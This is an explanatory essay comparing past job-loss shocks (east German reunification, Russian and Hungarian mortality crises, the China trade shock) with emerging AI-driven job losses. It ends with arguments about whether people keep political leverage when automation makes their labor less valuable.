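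Eastern German wages rose from about a third of the western level in mid-1990 to three-quarters by 1996, largely because western unions negotiated big increases. *What Happened to the Blooming Landscapes?* (Hunt, 2009) argues that these raises surely contributed to the jump in unemployment. The Czech Republic began with a similar economy but devalued its currency and kept wages low. Its employment fell by only about 9 percent between 1989 and 1992, according to figures that Burda and Hunt collected. Low wages would have been harder to sustain in eastern Germany, where workers could move west.

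A public agency, the Treuhand, was responsible for selling the state's companies. In July 1990 it owned more than 10,000 firms with about 4 million employees, and the law required it to sell the competitive firms quickly and liquidate the rest. An earlier study had found that 182 of 183 major enterprises spent more on production than they earned. By the end of 1994, the Treuhand had sold almost 60 percent of its firms, liquidated about 30 percent and lost 256 billion marks, according to *The Big Sell* (Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk, 2023).

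Mergele and colleagues found that eastern firms with western owners were more likely to survive than those with local owners, although many easterners believe that western companies bought their eastern rivals to shut them down. The Treuhand tended to sell the more productive firms, and about as many of those it sold survived for ten years as would have if it had chosen purely by productivity. Poor choices about which firms to sell therefore do not explain most of the losses. But this test compares different selections of firms, so it cannot show whether selling them more slowly would have saved more jobs.

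### What western money paid for

Registered unemployment in the east passed 15 percent in 1992. The figure was 33 percent including people in early retirement, training, temporary public jobs or involuntary part-time work. Earlier, in February 1991, 22 percent of eastern employees were on short-time work, in which an employer cuts hours and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Some of them had no work to do.

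Easterners also joined the western pension, health and unemployment systems. Sinn (2002), in *Germany's Economic Unification*, estimates that one in three marks spent in the east came from the west. Western politicians had good reasons to pay, since about a fifth of the united Germany's voters lived in the east and could move west freely.

The table uses figures from Burda and Hunt to show eastern Germany's progress as a percentage of the western level.

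| Measure | 1991 | 1995 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 43 | 73 | 73 |
| Weekly wages | 50 | 74 | 76 |
| Output per worker | 44 | 71 | 72 |

The money raised living standards quickly, and 81 percent of easterners saw their incomes rise during the transition. Some workers also found better employers. Findeisen, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Transforming Institutions* that early wage growth coincided with rapid movement of workers between plants.

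But the jobs did not come back in the first decade. The share of working-age eastern Germans with a job fell from 83 percent in 1990 to 65 percent in 1999, while the western share stayed at about 73 percent. Thirty years after reunification, output per worker was still 20 percent lower in the east than in the west, according to Mertens and Mueller (2020).

More than a million people, 6 percent of the eastern population, moved west between 1989 and 1991. Burda and Hunt think rising eastern wages persuaded others to stay but also raised unemployment. Births in the east fell from about 199,000 in 1989 to 79,000 in 1994, one of the steepest peacetime declines on record. Part of the decline came from women having children later, as western women did, and the eastern birth rate eventually caught up with the western one.

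### Why easterners lived longer

Death rates among younger eastern men rose briefly around 1990, partly because road deaths roughly doubled as people bought faster cars. Life expectancy then climbed quickly. In 1990, eastern women lived nearly three years less than western women, and eastern men about three and a half years less than western men. The gap for women has since closed, and the gap for men has shrunk by more than half. Migration is unlikely to explain this improvement, because the people who left were mostly young and healthy.

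Public spending probably explains some of it. *Can public spending reduce mortality disparities?* (Vogt and Kluge, 2015) estimates that each euro spent on pensions and health care in eastern Germany added an average of three hours of life. Per euro, health spending reduced mortality 2.5 times as much as pension spending, according to the Max Planck Society's *Three hours of life per euro*.

These estimates are hard to separate from the effects of cleaner air, better food and newer medicines, which reached the east in the same years. The gains were also largest among older people, many of whom had already retired when the factories closed. The estimates are therefore better evidence that health care and pensions lengthen older people's lives than that income support protects displaced workers.

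### Russia's surge in deaths

Russia's death rate rose from 11 per 1,000 people in 1990 to nearly 15.5 in 1994, according to *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012). Male life expectancy fell by almost seven years, to 57.6. Working-age men fared worst, and the death rate among men aged 35 to 44 rose 74 percent from 1989 to 1994. Heart disease, accidents, violence and alcohol poisoning accounted for much of the increase.

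Estimates of extra deaths across the formerly communist countries during the 1990s range from about 3 million to 7 million. They depend heavily on what researchers assume would have happened otherwise.

Mass unemployment cannot be the main cause, because Russia did not have it at the time. Industrial output fell 35 percent between 1990 and 1993, but industrial employment fell only 9 percent. Companies kept workers on but cut or delayed their wages, and high inflation reduced what those wages could buy. Russia is therefore a closer precedent for a collapse in the value of people's work than for a wave of layoffs.

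#### Towns that privatized quickly

Some researchers blame the speed at which Russia sold its state companies. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) tested this by studying 20 towns in European Russia that each depended on a single large company. In ten towns, the company had moved at least 90 percent of its shares into private hands within two years, while in the other ten it had moved less than half in any two years. The study paired towns that had been similar in 1991 in size, income, health care, pollution and death rates.

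Russia had no suitable records of individuals, so interviewers visited homes in 2014 and 2015 and asked people about their parents, siblings and male partners. The interviews produced usable histories for 12,086 men who were aged 20 to 69 in 1992. By the end of 1998, 10.6 percent of the men in the fast-privatizing towns had died, compared with 9.3 percent in the slow ones.

After adjusting for age, education and occupation, the researchers found that men's death rate was 17 percent higher in the towns that privatized fast (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 31 percent). Also adjusting for drinking, smoking, poverty and marital status reduced the difference to 13 percent. The lower figure may be an underestimate, since privatization could have killed some men by leading them to drink more. The estimates for women were similar in size, but most were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

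Two checks support the result. Death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before privatization. They also did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for most of the 1990s. However, the interviews relied on memories from 20 years earlier and missed families that had moved away. Officials may also have had reasons for privatizing some towns faster.

Job loss does not seem to explain the gap, because 13 percent of the men in each group of towns had been out of work in the 1990s. Azarova and colleagues suggest that fast privatization harmed people partly by ending the services that companies had provided. Many Russian workers had depended on their employer for housing, child care and a clinic. Insecurity among men who kept their jobs may also have contributed.

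The study explains only a small part of the crisis. In its main tests, the gap between the two kinds of town ranged from 13 to 21 percent, far smaller than the national increase. Most of the extra deaths must therefore have come from something that affected both.

#### Factory jobs and deaths in Hungary

Hungary is a better test of the effects of job loss because its companies dismissed far more people. Its manufacturing employment fell by 53 percent between 1987 and 1995. *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021) used similar interviews to study 42,800 people in 52 Hungarian towns. Between 1989 and 1995, men in towns that lost at least half of their industrial jobs had 21 percent higher odds of dying than men in towns that lost fewer. The study found no significant effect on women, and no difference between the two groups of towns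 before the job losses began.

In 514 Russian towns, the same team found about 0.4 to 0.5 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people for each 1 percent fall in industrial employment. The median town lost 39 percent of its industrial jobs between 1991 and 1999, which implies roughly 16 to 20 extra deaths a year per 100,000. By comparison, the national death rate rose by about 450 per 100,000 in the early 1990s.

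Scheiring and colleagues argue that their estimate is too low because employment figures miss the collapse in production and pay. A comparison of towns also cannot capture the effects of unpaid wages and inflation, which hit the whole country. The low estimate is therefore weak evidence that economic collapse did little damage, though it does suggest that factory layoffs alone caused few of the deaths.

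### The end of the anti-alcohol campaign

The main rival explanation is that the surge in deaths was partly a return to Russia's old trend after an anti-alcohol campaign. In 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cut alcohol production, raised prices and restricted sales. State alcohol sales fell by more than half by 1988, and deaths fell sharply. The campaign officially ended that year because it was unpopular and cost the government tax revenue, but drinking did not return to its earlier level until the early 1990s. People whom the campaign had kept alive may then have died as they started drinking heavily again.

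Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this by comparing Russian regions according to how much people drank before the campaign:

Dᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βₜ × Aᵢ + εᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is the death rate in region i and year t, and Aᵢ is alcohol consumption per person before 1985. The other terms capture lasting differences between regions (αᵢ), nationwide changes (γₜ) and everything else (εᵢₜ). If the explanation is right, βₜ should be negative during the campaign, when heavy-drinking regions would have benefited most, and positive after it.

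The estimates followed this pattern. In 1994, βₜ was 0.34 deaths per 1,000 people for each liter of pure alcohol. The median region had consumed 14.38 liters per person, which implies about 4.9 extra deaths per 1,000 (0.34 × 14.38). The implied extra deaths from 1992 to 1995 total 2.15 million, slightly more than the whole increase over the 1989 death rate. Controlling for local income, employment and privatization barely changed the results.

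That total is probably too high. It is based on the assumptions that the campaign's end would have caused no extra deaths in a region where nobody drank, and that the difference between heavy- and light-drinking regions was due only to the campaign. But economic hardship may have done more harm in heavy-drinking regions. The estimates also have wide margins of error.

In *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the same data and found that the pattern after the campaign largely disappeared unless the calculation allowed each region its own long-term trend. Regions where drinking had actually fallen more during the campaign did not have more deaths at the peak of the crisis. The original result also depended heavily on 18 regions in Siberia and the Far East, which had a fifth of the population.

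This reanalysis weakens the alcohol explanation without disproving it. Several of its researchers also worked on the privatization study, and the team chose which regions to separate partly by checking which ones influenced the result most. In the rest of Russia, regions where people had drunk more still had some extra deaths in 1994 and 1995, the worst years.

The two explanations are compatible. Almost everyone agrees that heavy drinking killed many of the men, but they disagree about why drinking increased. The end of the anti-alcohol campaign must account for some of the rise in deaths, because deaths in the late 1980s had been unusually low. But it cannot explain why male life expectancy also fell in Hungary, which had no such campaign, or why death rates differed between fast- and slow-privatizing towns under the same national alcohol policy. Economic collapse probably made cheap alcohol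 more deadly, much as factory closures and opioids seem to have made each other worse in the United States. The evidence is too weak to divide the deaths between the two causes.

### Whether transfers protected lives

The countries that lost the most jobs did not have the most deaths.

| | Eastern Germany | Hungary | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in employment | 35% (1989–1992) | 24% (1987–1995) | 16% (1987–1999) |
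| Support for people out of work | Western benefits, short-time work, early retirement | 70% of former pay for six months, with benefits for up to two years | Average benefit worth 12% of average pay in 1993 |
| Male life expectancy | Rose after a brief dip | Fell by 1.5 years | Fell by about 7 years |

Eastern Germany lost a third of its jobs in three years without a lasting rise in death rates. This is encouraging, given how many people died after much smaller job losses in American factory towns.

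It is harder to say how much the transfers helped. Eastern Germany also gained working courts, banks and hospitals almost at once, while the Russian state was losing its ability to collect taxes and deliver services. Eastern Germans could move to a rich region that spoke their language, and most Russians had nowhere comparable to go. Russians also drank more dangerously, often consuming large amounts in a short time. A comparison of only three countries cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of the transfers.

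Evidence from Hungary gives some support to the idea that transfers reduced deaths. Among men in towns with similar industrial job losses, the odds of dying were 1.7 percent lower for each additional percentage point of registered unemployment. Scheiring and colleagues think this may be because registered people received benefits. In Russia, only 12 percent of the unemployed received any help in 1992. But the Hungarian result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis, and the study did not compare people who received benefits with those who did not.

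The safest conclusion is that generous support, functioning institutions and the chance to move west together prevented a disaster in eastern Germany. All three depended on West Germany, which had about four times as many people and an economy that was still growing when the transfers began. A country where AI had displaced workers in every region would have no such region to rely on, although it might have much more output to share.

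### Why income support did not win over eastern voters

Eastern Germans' incomes rose, but few approved of how the transition had been handled. Workers protested against the Treuhand's decisions, some with hunger strikes, and in 1991 an assassin killed its president, Detlev Rohwedder. Thirty years later, only 10 percent of eastern Germans judged the agency's work a success. That figure covers only the agency, and many of the same people may still have been glad of reunification.

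Transfers replaced eastern Germans' lost income but did not give them ownership of businesses. Westerners bought most of the best companies, and Mergele and colleagues cite research showing that western households have about twice as much wealth as eastern ones. Many people who kept their income through early retirement or a temporary public job still lost an occupation they had expected to keep for life.

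Eastern German workers also lost bargaining power. Western unions had won them large raises in the early 1990s even though jobs were disappearing, but many eastern employers then left the collective agreements or never joined them. In 1998, these agreements covered about 63 percent of employees in the east and 76 percent in the west. By the early 2020s, they covered about 45 percent in the east and just over 50 percent in the west.

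For years, many dissatisfied easterners voted for the successor to the old communist party, now called The Left. More recently they have turned to the far-right Alternative for Germany. In the February 2025 federal election, the party came first in all five eastern states outside Berlin, with 32 to 39 percent of the vote, compared with 21 percent nationally. Politicians from both parties have campaigned against the Treuhand's record.

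The link between job loss in the 1990s and votes for the Alternative for Germany is uncertain. The party was founded in 2013, its main issue has been immigration, and many of its voters are too young to have worked under communism. No one knows how easterners would have voted with less financial support, and they might well have been angrier. But decades of transfers on this scale did not keep them satisfied with the parties that had provided the money.

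## How job loss from AI compares with past shocks

AI has caused nothing like eastern Germany's loss of a third of its jobs, although the technology has improved very quickly. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys showing that nearly half of American workers had taken up AI tools at work by 2025. The effects on employment are still small enough that researchers have to look for them in particular age groups and occupations.

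### What the labor data show

The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year.

A low unemployment rate does not rule out displacement by AI, because people who stop looking for work, as many did in areas with more robots, do not count as unemployed. A shrinking labor force is not evidence of displacement either, since retirement and lower immigration also shrink it. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. AI spending is also creating some jobs, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 in November.

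#### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment is for people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records through June 2026, covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

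Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If it had grown equally in both groups, there would now be 110 young workers in the exposed occupations for every 100 in 2022. There are 89 instead, which gives the study's main figure:

Shortfall = 1 − 89/110 ≈ 19%

The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Nela Richardson of ADP Research, part of the company that supplied the records, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2 percent in the year to June 2026, while employment in the least exposed rose by 0.6 percent.

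Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, much as German factories did when they installed robots. Base pay hardly changed. The job losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work and rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires. That could mean something else is hurting new graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge people learn in college. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially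 around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows yet how much.

#### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That was 160 percent more than a year earlier. Total announced cuts nevertheless fell by 41 percent over the same period, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

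The number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. CME Group (2026) reports 38,579 in May, fewer than 1,400 in October and 20,992 in November. The November total included cuts by insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology companies.

These numbers are a poor measure of how many people AI has replaced. Companies choose which reason to give, and some announcements describe plans for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for instance, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Angelo (2026) points out in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* that some technology companies have also cut staff to free up money for data centers. Those workers lost their jobs because of AI spending, not because AI could do their work.

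#### Call centers

Call centers are one of the few industries where total employment has fallen in a way that fits displacement by AI. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that worldwide employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines from 2009 until then.

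In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. Only 10.8 percent of the call center workers who changed jobs moved into better-paid ones in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

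The Philippines seems to be an exception. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing. That figure includes information technology and other business services as well as call centers. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes rapid growth in overseas call centers. Both accounts could be consistent with a global decline, because the decline began in rich countries and some of the work may have moved to cheaper ones.

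#### Forecasts

Some executives expect far larger losses than anyone has measured. Angelo reported in May 2026 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thought half of entry-level office jobs would disappear within eighteen months. By comparison, employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent in three and a half years. The technology is improving quickly, so the forecast is not impossible, but Suleyman's company sells AI, and no labor data yet point to losses on that scale.

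### Who is exposed to AI, and where they live

One way to judge such forecasts is to compare the people and places exposed to AI with those that suffered most from Chinese imports. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, argues that the two groups are not alike. EIG's *AI versus the China Shock* first measures how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output. About 82 percent of American workers were in industries with no increase, and another 14 percent were in industries with an increase of less than 15 percentage points. The remaining 5 percent, about 6 million people, all worked in manufacturing. In footwear, the increase was 77 percentage points.

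To measure exposure to AI, EIG uses an earlier study that asked people and an early version of GPT-4 which tasks AI could help someone finish in half the time or less. EIG then calculates the share of each occupation's tasks that qualify. Nobody knows how high that share must be before people start losing jobs, so EIG tries several cutoffs. Fewer than 1 percent of workers are highly exposed if the cutoff is 90 percent of tasks, but 27 percent are if it is 50 percent. The table compares that 27 percent with the workers most exposed to imports.

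| | Chinese imports | AI, half or more of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High school education or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed commuting zones, relative to the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

Stricter cutoffs for AI exposure make the exposed group even better educated and better paid. The general rise in Americans' schooling since the early 1990s explains only some of the difference between this group and the workers exposed to imports. Workers exposed to imports were 10.4 percentage points more likely than other workers at the time to have no more than a high school education, while those exposed to AI are 13.7 to 24.1 points less likely than other workers today, depending on the cutoff.

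EIG thinks these differences should make job losses easier to absorb. In the industries hit hardest by Chinese imports, low-paid workers lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. The highest earners were also the least likely to be out of work years after the Great Recession. And if losses are spread across the country, no single town will have a large part of its population looking for work at once.

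#### The case that losses will be concentrated

Angelo describes research at Tufts University in which Bhaskar Chakravorti built an index of 784 occupations and estimated that AI puts 9.3 million American jobs at risk. Chakravorti says that 14 metropolitan areas with many knowledge workers, including San Jose, Seattle and Boston, face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing areas and more than five times the income loss.

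Part of this disagreement comes from using different comparisons. EIG compares the most exposed places with the average place, while Chakravorti compares them with factory areas, which have fewer office jobs than average. If the 3.6 refers to the number of jobs rather than the share, it also partly reflects the size of cities like New York. Chakravorti's index predicts job losses, which could be more uneven than exposure if AI replaces people only in occupations where it can do nearly all the tasks.

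Even so, both agree that AI threatens better-educated and richer places than imports did. Those places would start with more savings and a larger tax base than a furniture town had. Chakravorti also expects displaced professionals to be politically forceful, because they know how to write, organize data and reach their representatives.

### Whether skilled workers would have other jobs to go to

EIG's evidence on education comes from periods when demand for educated workers was growing. Well-paid employees escaped the China shock largely by moving to other firms and industries, while companies were still hiring designers, managers and marketers. AI can do a growing share of that work. A degree may have protected people because there were plenty of jobs for graduates. If so, the evidence is a poor guide to a shock that removes those jobs.

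David Autor, one of the economists who first measured the effects of Chinese imports, said AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade ..." in an interview quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in *‘The gains will be substantial’*. He expects AI to affect particular tasks across many industries and regions, and to displace workers without eliminating whole professions. Imports hurt American manufacturers, whereas AI will make many firms more productive even as they cut staff.

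Higher productivity could create new work if customers buy much more of a service once it gets cheaper. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, gives the example of radiologists, whose numbers grew by about 10 percent over a decade in which AI took over parts of reading medical images. He also cites American manufacturing output, which rose by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024 after adjusting for prices. The manufacturing example weakens his case, because the sector employed far fewer people in 2024 than in 2001, which shows that output can grow a great deal without helping the workers who used to produce it.

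#### Work that remains may pay less

People might also keep working after AI can do everything they do. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a theoretical study, wages in such an economy stay above zero because computing power is limited. If copying an accountant's work takes computing power worth $40,000 a year, a firm might still employ an accountant for $40,000, but not for $80,000. Some jobs might stay entirely human, but only because they pay too little to be worth automating.

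Restrepo derives an upper limit on the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers:

Labor share ≤ H / (Q + H)

If replicating all human work would take 100 units of computing power and the economy has 100 units, workers can receive at most half of national income. If the economy's computing power grows to 9,900 units while the amount needed to replicate human work stays at 100, their share can be at most 1 percent. A smaller share would not necessarily make workers poorer, because total income would have grown enormously. Restrepo finds that wages would on average be higher than before AI could replicate all human work.

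This model describes the distant future, not the next few years. It assumes that computing power grows without limit and that markets are competitive, and it does not describe how people would live through the transition. But it does show that counting jobs is not enough to measure the harm to workers. An accountant who found another job might still have to accept much lower pay, as displaced miners and factory workers often did.

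### Speed, scale and spread

An evenly spread shock is easier to absorb only if it is small. If job losses are proportional to exposure, a shock from Chinese imports that eliminates 1 percent of jobs in the average commuting zone would eliminate 5.8 percent in the ten hardest-hit zones. An AI shock of the same average size would eliminate only 1.2 percent in the ten hardest-hit zones.

But EIG's broad group of exposed workers is 5.7 times as large as the group exposed to imports. If the same fraction of each group lost their jobs, the average zone would lose 5.7 percent of its jobs, and the ten most exposed would lose about 6.8 percent of theirs. Nearly the whole country would do as badly as the places that Chinese imports hit hardest. This calculation is rough, because no one knows what fraction of exposed workers AI will displace. The true figure could also exceed 27 percent, because that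 estimate is based on judgments made with an early version of GPT-4, and AI can now do much more.

In a shock like that, people could not escape by moving, as many eastern Germans and some retrained American workers did.

EIG acknowledges that installing an AI agent could be much quicker than opening a factory in China, and that if most of the exposed 27 percent lost their jobs at once, the drop in spending could be enormous. It accepts that comparisons with the China shock or any other historical shock would then be "pointless."

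It considers this unlikely because replacing millions of workers would take a huge number of data centers, which are slow and expensive to build. That is a good reason to doubt that it could happen overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt a shock lasting several years, which is still fast compared with most people's careers. Speed matters because firms can make small cuts by hiring fewer beginners, as they seem to be doing now, but have to dismiss existing staff to make large cuts quickly.

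EIG also argues that a national shock would be easier for the government to fight than a local one. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could not do much for a few factory towns, but it could cut rates if unemployment rose everywhere. Lower rates increase spending, which normally leads companies to hire. This should work well if AI leaves plenty of tasks that only people can do, but companies might buy more computing power instead of hiring if AI could meet most of the new demand more cheaply than people could.

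### What the evidence on deaths implies for office work

The mortality research seems surprisingly reassuring. Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that the effect of future shocks on deaths probably depends on how much of the job loss is in manufacturing. They estimate that during the Great Recession, deaths fell by 1.1 percent for each percentage point of employment lost in other sectors. At that rate, eliminating office jobs equal to 5 percent of the adult population would reduce deaths by about 5.5 percent.

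There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. Most of the evidence on lost service and office jobs comes from recessions, after which employers usually start hiring again. An office worker replaced by AI might never get a similar job back. A Newsday opinion piece makes the same distinction and suggests that people's prospects are much worse when a structural change also damages their community. It also suggests that trade may have done more harm than machines because it was more sudden. But the tariff cuts were gradual, and robots raised death rates too.

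Recessions save lives, perhaps partly because the air gets cleaner. Large job losses from AI might also lack this benefit, because EIG expects them to come with rapid economic growth.

The harm from AI job losses also depends on why factory job losses raise deaths. If the cause is losing a secure, well-paid job that is hard to replace, many office workers would be at risk, because the occupations most exposed to AI pay well. If the cause is more the decline of towns built around a single industry, a more evenly spread shock could do less harm. Death rates are also higher in Norway's routine occupations, including office jobs, which is a further but weak reason for concern.

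Recessions may also be more harmful than they first appear. In *Socioeconomic Decline and Death*, Schwandt and von Wachter studied Americans who started work during the deep recession of the early 1980s. From their late thirties, these workers had higher death rates than they otherwise would have, and the gap widened up to age 50. Heart disease and lung cancer were among the main causes.

The research by Finkelstein and colleagues covers the years up to 2016, when someone who finished college in 2009 was only about 29, so it could not have detected an effect that takes fifteen years to appear. The delay matters for AI because the clearest losses so far are among people just starting their careers. Unlike those who entered work in the early 1980s, they face low unemployment, and many could find jobs in less exposed occupations. Those who were 22 to 25 in 2026 will reach their late thirties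 around 2040, so it will be years before anyone can measure whether they suffer the same harm.

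## Whether people keep their leverage when labor loses its value

How people fare after losing their jobs depends heavily on what governments and companies do for them, which depends partly on how much leverage they have. The Ruhr's miners won generous support long after their coal had stopped making money, because politicians still could not ignore them. Several researchers fear that most people would lose this leverage if AI made their work unnecessary, even if the country became much richer. Their argument, which faces serious objections, draws on the history of democracy and on countries that depend on oil revenue.

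### The argument in four steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence governments and markets in two ways. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other requires no intention, because governments and companies cannot function unless large numbers of people cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

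In outline, the argument is:

1. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. This need makes it costly for them when people refuse to cooperate. A strike cuts output, unpaid taxes leave a hole in the budget, and soldiers who will not fire on a crowd can bring down a government.
3. AI that fills these roles removes the cost of refusal.
4. Governments and companies then have less reason to heed what people want, even if people can still vote.

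The first two steps are hard to dispute. Taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Even a dictator needs people to staff the police.

The third step depends on how completely AI replaces people. A small group can have great leverage if nobody else can do its work, so the technicians who keep data centers running might be able to halt an automated economy. But they might use that power only to benefit themselves.

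Workers also have more leverage before automation, while employers still need them, than after it. Striking American dockworkers used that leverage in 2024 to demand a total ban on automated gates, cranes and trucks. They didn't get one, but Dorrell reports that they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters had used theirs a year earlier to win limits on the use of AI in scripts.

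The fourth step is the most uncertain, because governments may also treat people well out of habit, law or conscience. Its main support is a theory about why ordinary people got the vote.

### Why elites extended the vote

In the early nineteenth century, small elites controlled most European governments. They gave the vote to poorer people, even though the new voters could use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites did so because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises alone.

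In an invented example, a country has two rich people who earn $60,000 a year each and eight poor people who earn $10,000 each, and only the rich can vote. The government can tax everyone's income at up to 40 percent, because at higher rates people hide what they earn. It shares the revenue equally among all ten people.

| Outcome | Income of each poor person | Income of each rich person |
|---|---|---|
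| No taxes or transfers | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Revolution that destroys half the economy | $12,500 | $0 |
| Democracy with a 40 percent tax | $14,000 | $44,000 |

The poor would gain from a revolution, and the rich would lose everything. The rich could try to calm the poor by paying the 40 percent tax for a while without giving up power. But the poor can organize a revolt only in some years, and the rich would stop paying as soon as the danger passed. If q is the share of years in which the poor can threaten a revolt, their average income under this arrangement is:

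Average income = $10,000 + q × $4,000

If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the poor would average only $10,400, so they would do better to revolt while they had the chance. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set the tax in every later year. The rich still keep $44,000 rather than nothing.

If the poor can threaten a revolt in eight years out of ten, they would average $13,200 from temporary transfers, and the rich could keep power. A more constant threat can therefore make democracy less likely. The example ignores that people value income more when they receive it sooner. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) revised the original paper, so these numbers illustrate the paper's basic logic but not its exact thresholds.

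The theory fits British history fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first major voting reform in 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution." People rioted in Hyde Park a year before the reform of 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national income in 1867 to 19 percent by 1927. Germany had a much stronger socialist party, and its rulers built a welfare state while keeping most power from parliament. It became a full democracy only in 1919, after defeat in the First World War had brought it close to revolution.

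#### Other explanations for democracy

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other forces contributed, including changing values, pressure from the middle class and competition between elite factions for new supporters. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, pointing out that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is a weak test, since people can riot or strike without guns, but his alternative explanations are plausible. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when governments needed soldiers and money. Industry also came to need educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to employers.

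Automation could weaken all these causes in different ways. If people won the vote because the army or the factories needed them, they would lose leverage as machines took over that work. If they won it because they could revolt, job loss might at first increase their leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that the threat of revolution is greatest when people have little to lose, as in a recession.

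Suppose AI cuts each poor person's income in the example from $10,000 to $2,000, while total output stays the same and the rich collect the difference. A successful revolution would still give each poor person $12,500. The 40 percent tax would now leave them with only $9,200, so even democracy might not satisfy them unless they could raise the tax.

AI would reduce people's leverage mainly by making revolts fail. If failed rebels end up with nothing, a poor person earning $10,000 has reason to revolt only if the chance of success is above 80 percent, while for someone earning $2,000, a 16 percent chance is enough. A government that let most people's incomes collapse would therefore need much better means of repression to stay safe from revolt.

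AI may make it easier for governments to suppress protest. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial recognition systems after unrest and that these systems helped to suppress further protests. But von Knebel notes that cheap autonomous weapons could also spread to groups outside government, which might make some revolts easier. It is hard to know whether governments or their opponents would gain more, and a country where both had such weapons could be dangerous to live in.

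### How AI could weaken people's influence

The simplest version of the argument is that automation would reverse the incentives behind this history. von Knebel suggests that elites would have more to lose from democracy, because greater inequality leads voters to demand more redistribution, and less to gain from it, because they would no longer need a willing army or an educated workforce. The present would then be an unusual period in which, because of industry, elites gain more from broad political rights than they lose.

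Elites would not necessarily abolish elections as soon as the balance changed, because existing democracies have laws, parties and armies that would make doing so risky. The argument is more convincing as a reason why democracy might not spread to new countries or return to places that had lost it.

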